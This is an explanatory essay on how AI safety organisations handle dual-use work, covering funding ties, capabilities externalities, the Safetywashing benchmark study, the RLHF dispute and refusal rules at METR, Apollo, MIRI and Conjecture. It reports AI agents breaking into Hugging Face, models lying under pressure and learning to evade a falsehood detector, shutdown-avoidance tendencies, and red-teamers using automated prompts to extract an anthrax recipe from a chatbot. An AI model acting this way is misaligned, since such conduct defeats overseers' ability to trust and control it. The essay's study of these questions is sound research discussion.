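# Mission purity and dual-use work in AI safety organisations

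## AI safety organisations and the choice they face

An AI safety organisation is a company, charity or public body that works to reduce the harm artificial intelligence may do. These harms range from chatbots helping someone make a weapon to future systems escaping human control. Much of the work to reduce them also makes AI systems more useful, which speeds up the development that worries the people doing the work. Some organisations refuse such work, while others take it on for the money, access to the best models and a say in how companies build them.

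Capabilities research aims to make AI systems do more, or do the same things more cheaply. For example, an engineer might write thousands of programming exercises, each with an automatic scorer, and have a model practise on them until it can write longer programs. Labs pay well for such exercises, which are known in the industry as "reinforcement learning environments". Safety research aims to reduce harm. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes how four experts at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. It declined, so they sent it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe. The institute shares such findings with the companies, which try to fix the hole.

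Many real projects are harder to sort than those two examples. In this dispute, dual-use work is work that serves safety and also advances capabilities. A safety project's capabilities externality is the gain in general capability it causes as a side effect, and researchers disagree about how to measure that gain.

"Dual-use" has an older meaning in export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses. American AI policymakers borrowed the word in roughly that sense. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, used the term "dual-use foundation models" in comments to the US government for general-purpose models whose abilities could also help an attacker. A tool for catching a model's mistakes may have no military use and still be dual-use in the sense that divides safety organisations.

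### Who does the work, and who pays for it

The most capable models come from a few companies known as the frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Investors and customers pay very large sums to fund the labs' work, including their safety teams. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded with safety as its stated purpose, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, as Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

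The labs employ many safety researchers, though nobody has a good count. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put 40 full-time technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, out of roughly 600 in the whole field. The lab figures are probably too low. The author guessed them from staff pages, LinkedIn and published research. When readers objected, the author conceded that the labs had grown fast and might have many more people who work on safety some of the time.

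A safety team inside a lab has direct access to the lab's models, which no outsider has. That advantage has grown, because by late 2026 the labs' own models do a growing share of AI research, and the strongest are not public, so outsiders need a lab's permission to study them. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from general release for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world.

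Companies that sell safety tools get their money from investors and, eventually, from customers. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced $150 million from investors at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, and its platform is used to monitor models in use and to shape them during training. It can do much of its research on models that anyone can download. A company like this wants a frontier lab to give it a contract or access to the internals of a bigger model.

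Apollo Research (2026) joined this group in January 2026, when it left its nonprofit sponsor and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. It raised money from investors and set up a team to sell monitoring for AI coding agents, which are models that write and run software with little supervision. To guard its purpose, it reserved the third of its three current board seats, and a future sixth seat, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and have a mandate to put the mission first.

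Nonprofit research groups depend on donors, and often on a single donor. Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI called Redwood in after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Epoch AI, which publishes data on the progress of AI, lists the larger gifts it has received since 2022 in *Funders*. Those with a stated amount total about $50 million, of which about $48 million came from Coefficient Giving. Epoch also does contract work for the labs. It built a mathematics benchmark with OpenAI and has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI.

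Donors' money is partly tied to the labs. Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, though Stan notes that this projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI both listing their shares. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what a crash in the labs' valuations would do to safety funding, and suspects that even the older donors, such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, have much of their wealth tied to AI. A group that turns down a lab's contract and relies on gifts like these isn't building anything for the lab, but its budget may still rise and fall with the lab's share price.

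Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test AI labs' models or safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, is about as strict about funding as any organisation in the field. It has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from frontier-lab employees. Its policy was once looser. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from lab employees outside senior management if they made up less than half its funding. METR does accept substantial free use of the companies' models and could hardly do its work without them.

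An evaluator that takes no money from AI labs can still depend on their goodwill, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information. In return, any of them could withdraw silently at any point before approving what METR might disclose. METR writes that its need for good working relationships affected its judgment calls, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for disclosing this influence.

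Evaluators who get access must also keep secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved may know which developer's unreleased model they are testing. Apollo Research wants evaluators to have deeper, "employee-equivalent access". It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught something like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

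Government institutes are publicly funded. The British one has about 100 staff and £360 million, The New York Times reported, while its American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has about $10 million this year. The British institute, which calls itself AISI, also funds research. In February 2026 it announced a first group of 60 alignment research projects in a £27 million programme. The American centre's agreements with developers are voluntary, and the British institute has no regulatory power and does not learn how the labs train their top models. Even so, by May 2026 the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

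Campaign groups need the least from the labs. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a ban on developing superintelligent AI, and a group with that aim has no use for a lab's contract. Private donors fund this work, but unevenly. *AI Safety Advocates Are Spending Tens of Millions* (International Business Times, 2026) describes how researchers, tech workers and other individuals backed pro-safety candidates in the 2026 US midterm elections. Grassroots groups have received much less money, and *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) calls them "very underfunded" compared with the rest of the field.

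### An invented case: the detector group

Suppose a nonprofit of twelve researchers has enough grant money for one more year. They have built a detector that reads a language model's internal activity and estimates whether the claim the model has just made is false. They want people to catch a model's errors, and perhaps one day its lies, before anyone acts on them. A frontier lab offers them $3 million and access to its strongest unreleased model. In return, the lab may run the detector on its products and use it in training so that the next model learns to make fewer mistakes.

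Goodfire researchers have already published work close to this. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) worked with Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google. They had a stronger model with web search mark the claims in Gemma's answers as supported or false, then trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) to predict those marks. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the retraction or correction, and that score was the reward in training. With the full system running, Gemma was 58% less likely to make false claims, and the probes were about 90 times cheaper to run than the original grader.

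Of those 58 points, only 10 came from the model itself making fewer false claims. Placing its corrections into the answer as it wrote accounted for 35, and the corrections themselves for 13. Most of the benefit therefore depended on keeping the monitor switched on, which sounds like safety work, but paying customers also want a model that gets its facts right.

By accepting, the detector group could gain money for some years of salaries and computing. It would also find out whether its method works on the most powerful systems, which it cannot learn from small open models. It would gain adoption, meaning that those who build and deploy the leading models would use its method. Adoption matters because a detector that no lab runs protects very few people. The group's staff would also know the lab's engineers, who might listen to them when the lab next makes a decision about monitoring.

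The losses are harder to quantify. The group would help make a stronger product, and perhaps help the lab pull ahead in a race that the group would like to slow. It might also make its own detector less useful, because a model trained against a detector can learn to make the kind of false claim that the detector misses. Prasad and colleagues ran their scoring probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which makes it harder for the model in training to evade them by changing its own internals, but that model could still learn to write text that the probes misjudge. The group might become more cautious about criticising the lab that pays it, and donors and recruits who chose it for its independence might go elsewhere.

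Another danger is mission drift, in which an organisation's work gradually moves away from its original purpose. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, defends selling safety tools in *The case for AGI safety products*, but he also warns of "getting pulled sideways". An organisation sells safety evaluations to labs, the labs also ask for capability evaluations and reinforcement learning environments, which pay better, and the work shifts towards those. Hobbhahn writes that for almost every such trade, there is some argument that it will be better for safety in the long run. Sometimes the argument is true, but it is very hard for people whose salaries depend on it to tell when, and he counts himself among those at risk.

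If the detector group turns the offer down as a matter of policy, it practises mission purity, which means declining dual-use work even when the work would bring money, access or influence. Such a policy is usually a refusal rule, a stated limit on the research, publications, clients, funders or hires an organisation will accept. The rule can be partial. The group could offer the detector for monitoring only and forbid its use in training, if the lab would sign those terms and outsiders could check that it kept to them.

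Whether a refusal achieves anything depends a good deal on replaceability, the degree to which others would do the same work anyway. Refusing may keep an idea out of training for years if the idea is hard to find. But if the lab's own staff could build the same detector in three months, the group gives up $3 million for a three-month delay. The delay may be even shorter, since the labs' models are doing more and more of the research.

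## What makes safety work dual-use

Whether the detector group should take the lab's $3 million depends partly on how much more capable the detector would make the lab's models. That gain is the detector's capabilities externality, a term Hendrycks and Mazeika introduced in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). Economists use "externality" for a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a deal, such as smoke from a factory. The word fits quite well here because the lab and the group would both welcome a smarter product, while any extra risk would fall on everyone else.

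Hendrycks and Mazeika explain the idea with three models. Researchers start with model A and try to raise its score on some measure of safety. They might end up with model B, which is safer by that measure but no smarter than A, or model C, which is both safer and smarter. The added intelligence in C is the externality. A smarter model may make fewer dangerous mistakes, but it may also give better help to someone building a weapon. Since the effect could go either way, Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to leave general capability to the many people already working on it.

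Research on truthful models can easily mix safety with capabilities. A model can become more truthful by getting more facts right, by better judging how sure it should be, or by no longer asserting things it doesn't believe. Getting more facts right is ordinary capabilities research, so Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend working on calibration and honesty instead. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) gives some support for treating honesty separately. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power answered more accurately but also lied more under pressure, with a correlation of about −60% between computing power and honesty.

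### How a safety project speeds up AI

The clearest case is a method that makes a model better at its work. If the lab trains its next model on the detector's verdicts and that model gets more facts right, it has become more capable, and an ordinary benchmark (a standard test that scores models) will probably show the improvement.

A safety project can also make a model easier to sell without making it more capable. A hospital that won't buy a chatbot because it invents drug doses might buy the same chatbot with a detector that flags them. The lab could then spend the hospital's money on chips and researchers, which would help it build a more capable model a year later.

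Safety research can produce knowledge that helps make models more capable, and this effect is hard to trace. A safety team may publish an explanation of why models fail at some task, which developers then use to fix the failure. Or the team may publish a hard test, and labs start competing for the top score.

Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that researchers measure how their method affects both its safety goal and something that correlates with general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. In their example, more accurate image models also tended to be better at detecting abnormal inputs, but some methods improved detection with little gain in accuracy. Many teams could run a check like this, but it would miss the hospital sale and anything that builders learned from reading the paper.

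### The Safetywashing study

Two years later Hendrycks and Mazeika joined a larger attempt at measurement. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. If they don't, a company can raise its "safety" scores by training a bigger model and advertise the result as safety progress, which is the practice the title refers to.

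The researchers first needed a single number for capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as school maths, medical questions and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the weighted sum of the benchmark scores that varied most between models, and used that sum as each model's capability score. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models, so a model that did well on one test tended to do well on the others.

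Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the models on each safety benchmark, reversing the scale where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model, and compared this ranking with the models' ranking by capability score. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 100% when two rankings agree completely, −100% when one is the reverse of the other, and around zero when they are unrelated. They treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

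Five invented models are enough to do the sum by hand:

| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Capability score | Truthfulness quiz | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 | −2 | 35 | 62 |
| B | 40 | 60 | −0.5 | 48 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 55 | 0 | 44 | 45 |
| D | 50 | 65 | 0.5 | 57 | 70 |
| E | 70 | 70 | 2 | 71 | 55 |

Model A scored 30 in maths, 20 below the average of 50. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are, is 14.1, so A is 1.41 standard deviations below average. Its knowledge score is also 1.41 standard deviations below average. Principal component analysis gives two tests equal weight when their scores tend to agree, so model A's capability score is (−1.41 − 1.41)/√2, or −2.

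For the Spearman correlation, rank the models from 1 to 5 on capability and again on the safety test, and take the difference d between each model's two ranks. With n models, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

On the truthfulness quiz, only B and C change places, so the d² values add up to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, or 90%, which makes the quiz close to another capability test. On jailbreak resistance (how well a model withstands prompts meant to trick it into misbehaving), the d² values add up to 26 and ρ is −30%, so this test seems to measure something other than capability.

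The real benchmarks varied just as widely:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
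| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people have written | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. Small choices in scoring made a large difference. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's confidence matches its record. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration that also rewards a model for being right, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another measure had 20.1%.

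The study measured whether more capable models do better on a safety test. The debate about dual-use work concerns the reverse, whether a safety project makes models more capable, so these figures don't measure capabilities externalities. Suppose a training trick adds ten points to every invented model's truthfulness score and changes nothing else. The models stay in the same order and the correlation stays at 90%, even though the trick has no capabilities externality.

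A high correlation is better evidence that a project is a waste of time than that it is dangerous. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* advises safety researchers to work on problems that bigger models won't solve, since capability researchers will take care of the rest. That may be good advice, but it doesn't show that working on the other problems is dangerous.

The correlations also don't show what causes what. A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer, so their makers had more safety research to draw on. Capability and safety could therefore rise together without either causing the other. A co-author agreed that nobody should infer a causal link, and that the results depend on which models and tests are included.

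Correlations between safety scores and general capability can depend heavily on which models are tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined safety tests for AI agents, including one that shows a model the record of an agent's actions and asks whether they were unsafe. The share of harmless records that a model correctly judged harmless had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge across the first nine models, but 0.16 when the sample grew to twenty. A score that also counted how many unsafe records the model caught had a correlation of 0.71 across the same twenty. The 2024 study used 26 chat models, so its results are less fragile than those from a sample of nine, but its exact percentages still warrant some caution.

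Wang and colleagues also compared models from the same company. If capability were driving safety scores, the two should correlate within each company's range too. Some of these correlations were positive and others negative, averaging −0.14 for refusing to blackmail or leak secrets in invented scenarios and +0.26 for resisting jailbreaks. Models from different companies with similar knowledge scores differed in safety. Each company supplied only a few models, so this evidence is weak, but it suggests that developers' choices matter a good deal. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents choose to use dangerous abilities, likewise found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability.

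Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and partly confirmed the older result. Benchmarks for ethics and bias, among others, correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. But among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, scoring format predicted better than subject which benchmarks would agree. Two tests may rank models alike because both are multiple choice or because an AI grader marks both, so some of what looks like shared capability may be skill at a type of test.

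### The dispute over human-feedback training

At least one argument about an externality has included numbers, the one over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a chatbot's answers. Developers train a separate "reward model" to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as safety research. He saw it as groundwork for harder methods, such as having AIs debate in front of a human judge. In late 2022 OpenAI used RLHF in ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

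RLHF helps capabilities mainly by making a model fit to sell. A raw language model continues whatever text it gets, while a chatbot trained with RLHF answers the question and is less likely to embarrass the company selling it. RLHF also rewards smartness directly, because it trains models on users' preferences and, as Hendrycks and Mazeika noted, users prefer smarter answers. Ren and colleagues found a 62.1% correlation between capability and scores on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes that they classed as an alignment benchmark. A year later *PropensityBench* used the same ranking, by then called LMArena, as its measure of general capability.

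Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought RLHF mattered little to revenue at that point, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted it anyway once it did matter. He also expected safety researchers to have contributed little to AI progress, because they were a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up. He doubted that holding back would delay progress much, because people would underestimate the models for longer and then rush to catch up. He guessed that his RLHF and early language-model work had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it, and had brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer.

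Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as $10 billion of investment. Christiano credited the free chat interface and a better underlying model. He also said that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have built something as good without him. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too and might have dropped the work if someone had argued hard enough against it. This is a good reply, because showing that others would have done the same work anyway requires an example of a team with no ties to the people who did it.

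Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka was counting all AI investment, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, so his $10 billion was 2–5% of the total. Christiano was willing to accept that. He estimated that the whole ChatGPT release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka thought it was more like 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the release started a race between Google and Microsoft. These estimates cover the whole release, and RLHF was responsible for only part of its effect.

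Both sides looked for natural experiments. OpenAI had released two closely related models, one with RLHF and one without. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement with RLHF, though the models may have differed in other ways. Then in early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot began insulting its users, and Habryka took this as a sign of what a company gets without RLHF. But the claim that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF was an outsider's guess, and Microsoft may just have trained the model badly.

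Another commenter argued that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have invented RLHF anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner is a difference, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefit. He is right, but if RLHF was coming anyway, its benefit to safety was also just a matter of timing. He then has to argue that giving safety researchers some extra years of practice with human feedback was worth bringing dangerous AI some days or weeks closer.

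### Interpretability, oversight and evaluations

There is less quantitative evidence that interpretability is dual-use. An engineer who can see why a model loses track of a long calculation is better placed to fix it, and a lab can use probes as a reward in training, as Goodfire did. The training itself modestly reduced false claims, but that result covers one kind of error in one small model. Ren and colleagues left interpretability out of their study because it had no established benchmarks. The belief that interpretability is dual-use therefore rests mostly on a plausible account of how it could improve capabilities.

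*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) raises a different worry, that techniques for controlling a model's behaviour in fine detail may also help malicious people get what they want from it. This doesn't count as an externality here because it isn't a gain in general capability, but a good interpretability tool might both increase general capability and make misuse easier.

Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check themselves, for example by having another AI point out the flaws in a proof. It is dual-use in an unusually direct way, because a lab that can tell good work from bad on very hard tasks can also train its models to do those tasks. Ren and colleagues go further, arguing that many oversight methods are repackaged capability methods. Their evidence is that scores on GPQA and QuALITY, two datasets that oversight researchers often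 use, have correlations of 77.7% and 88.8% with capability.

That shows the questions test capability, which is expected because studying how to supervise hard work requires hard tasks. An oversight experiment can keep the model fixed and measure whether a human judge does better with help than without it. The important question is then how much the help improves the next round of training, which a correlation across models can't measure. But Ren and colleagues make the fair point that researchers drift away from careful comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular. They cite earlier work on image models' resistance to corrupted inputs, where the first metrics corrected for general capability but later studies used metrics that tracked it more closely.

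Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, without changing it, so that a company or government gets some warning before the model can do something dangerous. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* distinguishes "diagnostic" benchmarks, which show whether a model has crossed some threshold, from "hill-climbing" benchmarks, on which researchers try to raise scores. The same set of questions can be used either way. GPQA was intended to help experts get truthful answers from AI systems that know more than they do, but by 2026 Wang and colleagues were using it to measure capability. The mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI built with OpenAI could also serve both purposes.

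Any estimate of the size of this effect is close to guesswork. One respondent to *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists about research priorities, feared that the capability gains from forecasting and evaluation work could offset its safety benefits, but gave no figure. Common sense suggests that a public test with thousands of automatically marked problems is more useful to AI developers than a private test that ends in a two-page warning to a regulator.

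### Weighing safety against capability

Whether a project is worth doing depends on how much it improves safety as well as on its capabilities externalities. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore propose improving the ratio of safety to capabilities, although they add that avoiding capabilities externalities altogether would be more cautious.

A toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses, helps to show what the ratio should be. AI systems keep getting more capable, and meanwhile safety research raises the level of capability that people can handle safely. What counts is how much safety progress people have made by the time AI reaches each level. If a project speeds AI up, everybody else working on safety has less time, and the world loses the work they would have done. So the project's net effect is

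Net safety gain = ΔS − s × ΔT

Here ΔS is the safety progress that the project adds, ΔT is the number of weeks by which it brings dangerous AI closer, and s is the safety progress that everyone else makes in a week. The project does good if ΔS/ΔT is greater than s. With invented units and invented projects, the sums look like this:

| Project | ΔS | ΔT (weeks) | ΔS/ΔT | Net gain if s = 2 | Net gain if s = 5 |
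|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private test for a regulator | 1 | 0 | no limit | +1 | +1 |
| Detector for use in training | 10 | 2 | 5 | +6 | 0 |
| Training for politer answers | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | −1 | −7 |

The ratio separates the detector from the politeness training, which would look equally bad on capability gain alone, at two weeks each. If s is 2, a group that refuses all dual-use work gets +1 from the private test and gives up +6 from the detector. The ratio shows only whether a project helps or hurts, and the net gain shows by how much. The private test has the best ratio in the table but does little good.

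Much also depends on s. Christiano expects most of the effective safety work to come once researchers have systems that are close to dangerous. If so, s was small in 2018, and losing a week did less harm then than it does in late 2026. Time also lets governments pass laws and train inspectors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that automated research could speed up AI without speeding up human institutions to match. Counting the institutions' work as safety progress raises s, and at s = 5 the detector only breaks even.

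One objection is that nobody can know ΔS or ΔT before doing the work, and there is plenty of evidence for it. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict even which benchmarks would correlate with capability, and for most of the fields they studied they could list persuasive arguments on both sides. Forecasts of safety gains go wrong too. Christiano expected debate and similar methods to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Even in hindsight, two well-informed people's estimates of ΔT for ChatGPT ranged from 1 to 16 weeks, which at s = 2 means a loss of 2 to 32 units.

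ΔS may not be a single number. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that eight safety benchmarks measured three separate abilities across 134 models. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) used different tests on 24 models and found a single general factor, though models' tendency to protect themselves from shutdown or change didn't fit the pattern. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the Safetywashing data and found that many of the low-correlation safety benchmarks also correlated weakly with each other. A project that improves one kind of safety may therefore not improve the kind that turns out to matter.

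*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that pays only for projects whose measured correlation with capabilities stays under a set limit. But the Safetywashing method gives a correlation for a benchmark across many models, so it can't produce one for a project that hasn't started. Even a finished project with a low correlation can still help a lab sell its product.

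The objection applies to refusing too, because anyone who turns down dual-use work on these grounds is also relying on a guess about the size of ΔS/ΔT. The detector group could reduce its uncertainty by training a small open model with its detector and measuring changes in false claims and general ability. This would give it a rough idea of the direct effect within a few weeks, though it would still have to guess at the sales and at what the lab's engineers would learn.

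## What organisations refuse, and how firmly

A trial on a small open model would help the detector group judge one offer, but many safety organisations prefer to decide in advance with a refusal rule. These rules have little in common. METR takes no money from AI companies, while Apollo Research charges them market rates but starts every new project at its strictest level of secrecy. Mission purity covers several policies, and an organisation can adopt one without the others.

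The rules also vary in firmness. The detector group could adopt an absolute ban, under which nobody may ever train a model on its detector. It could set a threshold, such as accepting lab contracts until they supply a fifth of its income. Or it could review each offer on its merits. Reviews often have a default answer, which matters a lot because a committee that needs a reason to accept will accept less often than one that needs a reason to refuse.

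### Research topics and publication

Absolute bans on research topics tend to cover extreme cases. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo promises never to "actively train AI models for catastrophically dangerous behavior". It runs other experiments only if the benefits clearly outweigh the harms. Even the ban requires some judgement about which behaviour counts as catastrophic. Apollo published these norms two months before it became a for-profit company and still listed them on its website in 2026.

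The best-known publication rule comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety groups. In its *2018 update* (2018), MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI was working on "deconfusion", its term for making muddled ideas about minds and goals clear enough to reason about. It hoped for insights deep enough to help align AI, but these might also help people build it. MIRI also thought its researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to ask whether each new idea was safe to share.

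The policy covered MIRI's research overall, and it didn't stop people from joining. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) says the institute had added three research staff since its 2017 fundraiser and expected to reach six to eight hires by the end of 2019, though some of the three may have joined before the announcement. In December 2020 MIRI's director, Nate Soares, wrote that this line of research had largely failed. MIRI had published little of it, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the secrecy had protected dangerous ideas or just unsuccessful ones.

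In 2024 MIRI turned to policy and public outreach because it had come to doubt that anyone would solve the technical problem in time. One supporter who welcomed the change wondered whether staff hired for their technical knowledge could manage the switch. Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky then wrote a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It is unclear whether MIRI ever formally dropped the 2018 rule, but persuading the public requires publishing, and most of MIRI's work no longer follows the rule.

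Conjecture, an AI company in London, wrote a more detailed rule. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers "infohazards", information that could do harm if it spread, including ideas that would speed up AI. Conjecture classes each project as secret (only named individuals may know about it), private (only chosen groups may know) or public (anyone may know). The company's founders had found infohazards hard to handle at EleutherAI, an open-source research community where most discussion was public.

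Conjecture shared its policy partly so that outsiders could hold the company to it. But one reader complained that the document explains who decides and gives little help with how, because project leads and a coordinator use their own judgement. An outsider could probably tell if Conjecture skipped the procedure, but not if it followed the procedure badly. The policy is still on Conjecture's website, which is weak evidence that the company follows it in 2026. In its early years, Anthropic also reviewed its releases one by one and treated no research area as automatically safe to publish.

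### Clients and funders

METR's rules on lab money still apply in 2026. It used to accept gifts from frontier-lab employees up to a limit but now bans them, and it states the ban beside the donation instructions in *Why donate?*. Labs also give METR free tokens, the units in which they charge for model use, and METR uses these for engineering and general research as well as evaluations. A lab probably couldn't secure a favourable report by providing free tokens, but it could put pressure on METR by threatening to withdraw them.

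Apollo has nearly the opposite rule. It generally asks the labs to pay, because it wants evaluators to earn a fair price, as they do in older industries. It refuses payment that depends on the result, and it takes no grants or investments from any organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate. A fee at least has a stated purpose, while a grant can create a vaguer sense of obligation. But a firm that depends on fees wants the next contract, and refusing payment tied to results doesn't remove that incentive.

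Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, falls between the two. In November 2026 it agreed to spend six weeks inside OpenAI reviewing the company's alignment tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

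An organisation can also accept a client but refuse some of the client's terms. Apollo joined the same OpenAI programme with a team of six for four months. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says OpenAI's agreement to let it explain the limits of its work was an essential part of the deal. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't ask for removals just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way.

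None of these rules deals with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with deeper access on terms they haven't settled. Transluce will therefore probably be writing about OpenAI while negotiating with it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations, can't stop a lab from using future access to influence a present evaluation.

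Rules about money also do little to satisfy critics who object to other kinds of ties. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic requires that its evaluators hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially. METR, which now has employee-like access at Anthropic, seems to meet both requirements. But in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) denies that METR is independent. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. He notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics have attacked evaluators over their ties to effective altruism, a movement that funds much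 AI safety work.

### Hires and later jobs

Published rules about whom a safety organisation may hire are hard to find. Most written rules about staff cover who may work on a particular assessment. Apollo, for example, keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off the team that evaluates it. OpenAI has to approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for conflicts of interest. That's reasonable for security, but it gives OpenAI some say over who assesses it.

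AEF-1 also has an employment check, but according to Bak-Coleman it misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. He gives the hypothetical example of Andy, an evaluator who is still assessing a company when it offers him a job at four times his salary. Andy worries that he won't get the job if his report is lukewarm.

A cool-off period, which makes people wait before they move between an evaluator and a company it has assessed, would reduce Andy's temptation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists cool-off periods among its protocols for the programme that Apollo and Transluce joined. The threshold here is the length of the wait. A longer wait protects the assessment better, but it also deters researchers who might want to work at a lab one day, and they are often the people best able to evaluate one.

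| What the rule covers | Example | Firmness | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research topics | Apollo: no training for catastrophically dangerous behaviour | Absolute ban | Still posted |
| Publication | MIRI: results stay internal unless someone decides to release them | Review, with "no" as the default | Formal status unclear |
| Publication | Conjecture: secret, private or public projects | Case-by-case review | Still posted, practice unclear |
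| Clients | Apollo: no payment that depends on the result | Absolute ban | Still posted |
| Funders | METR: no donations from frontier-lab employees | Absolute ban, formerly a threshold | In force |
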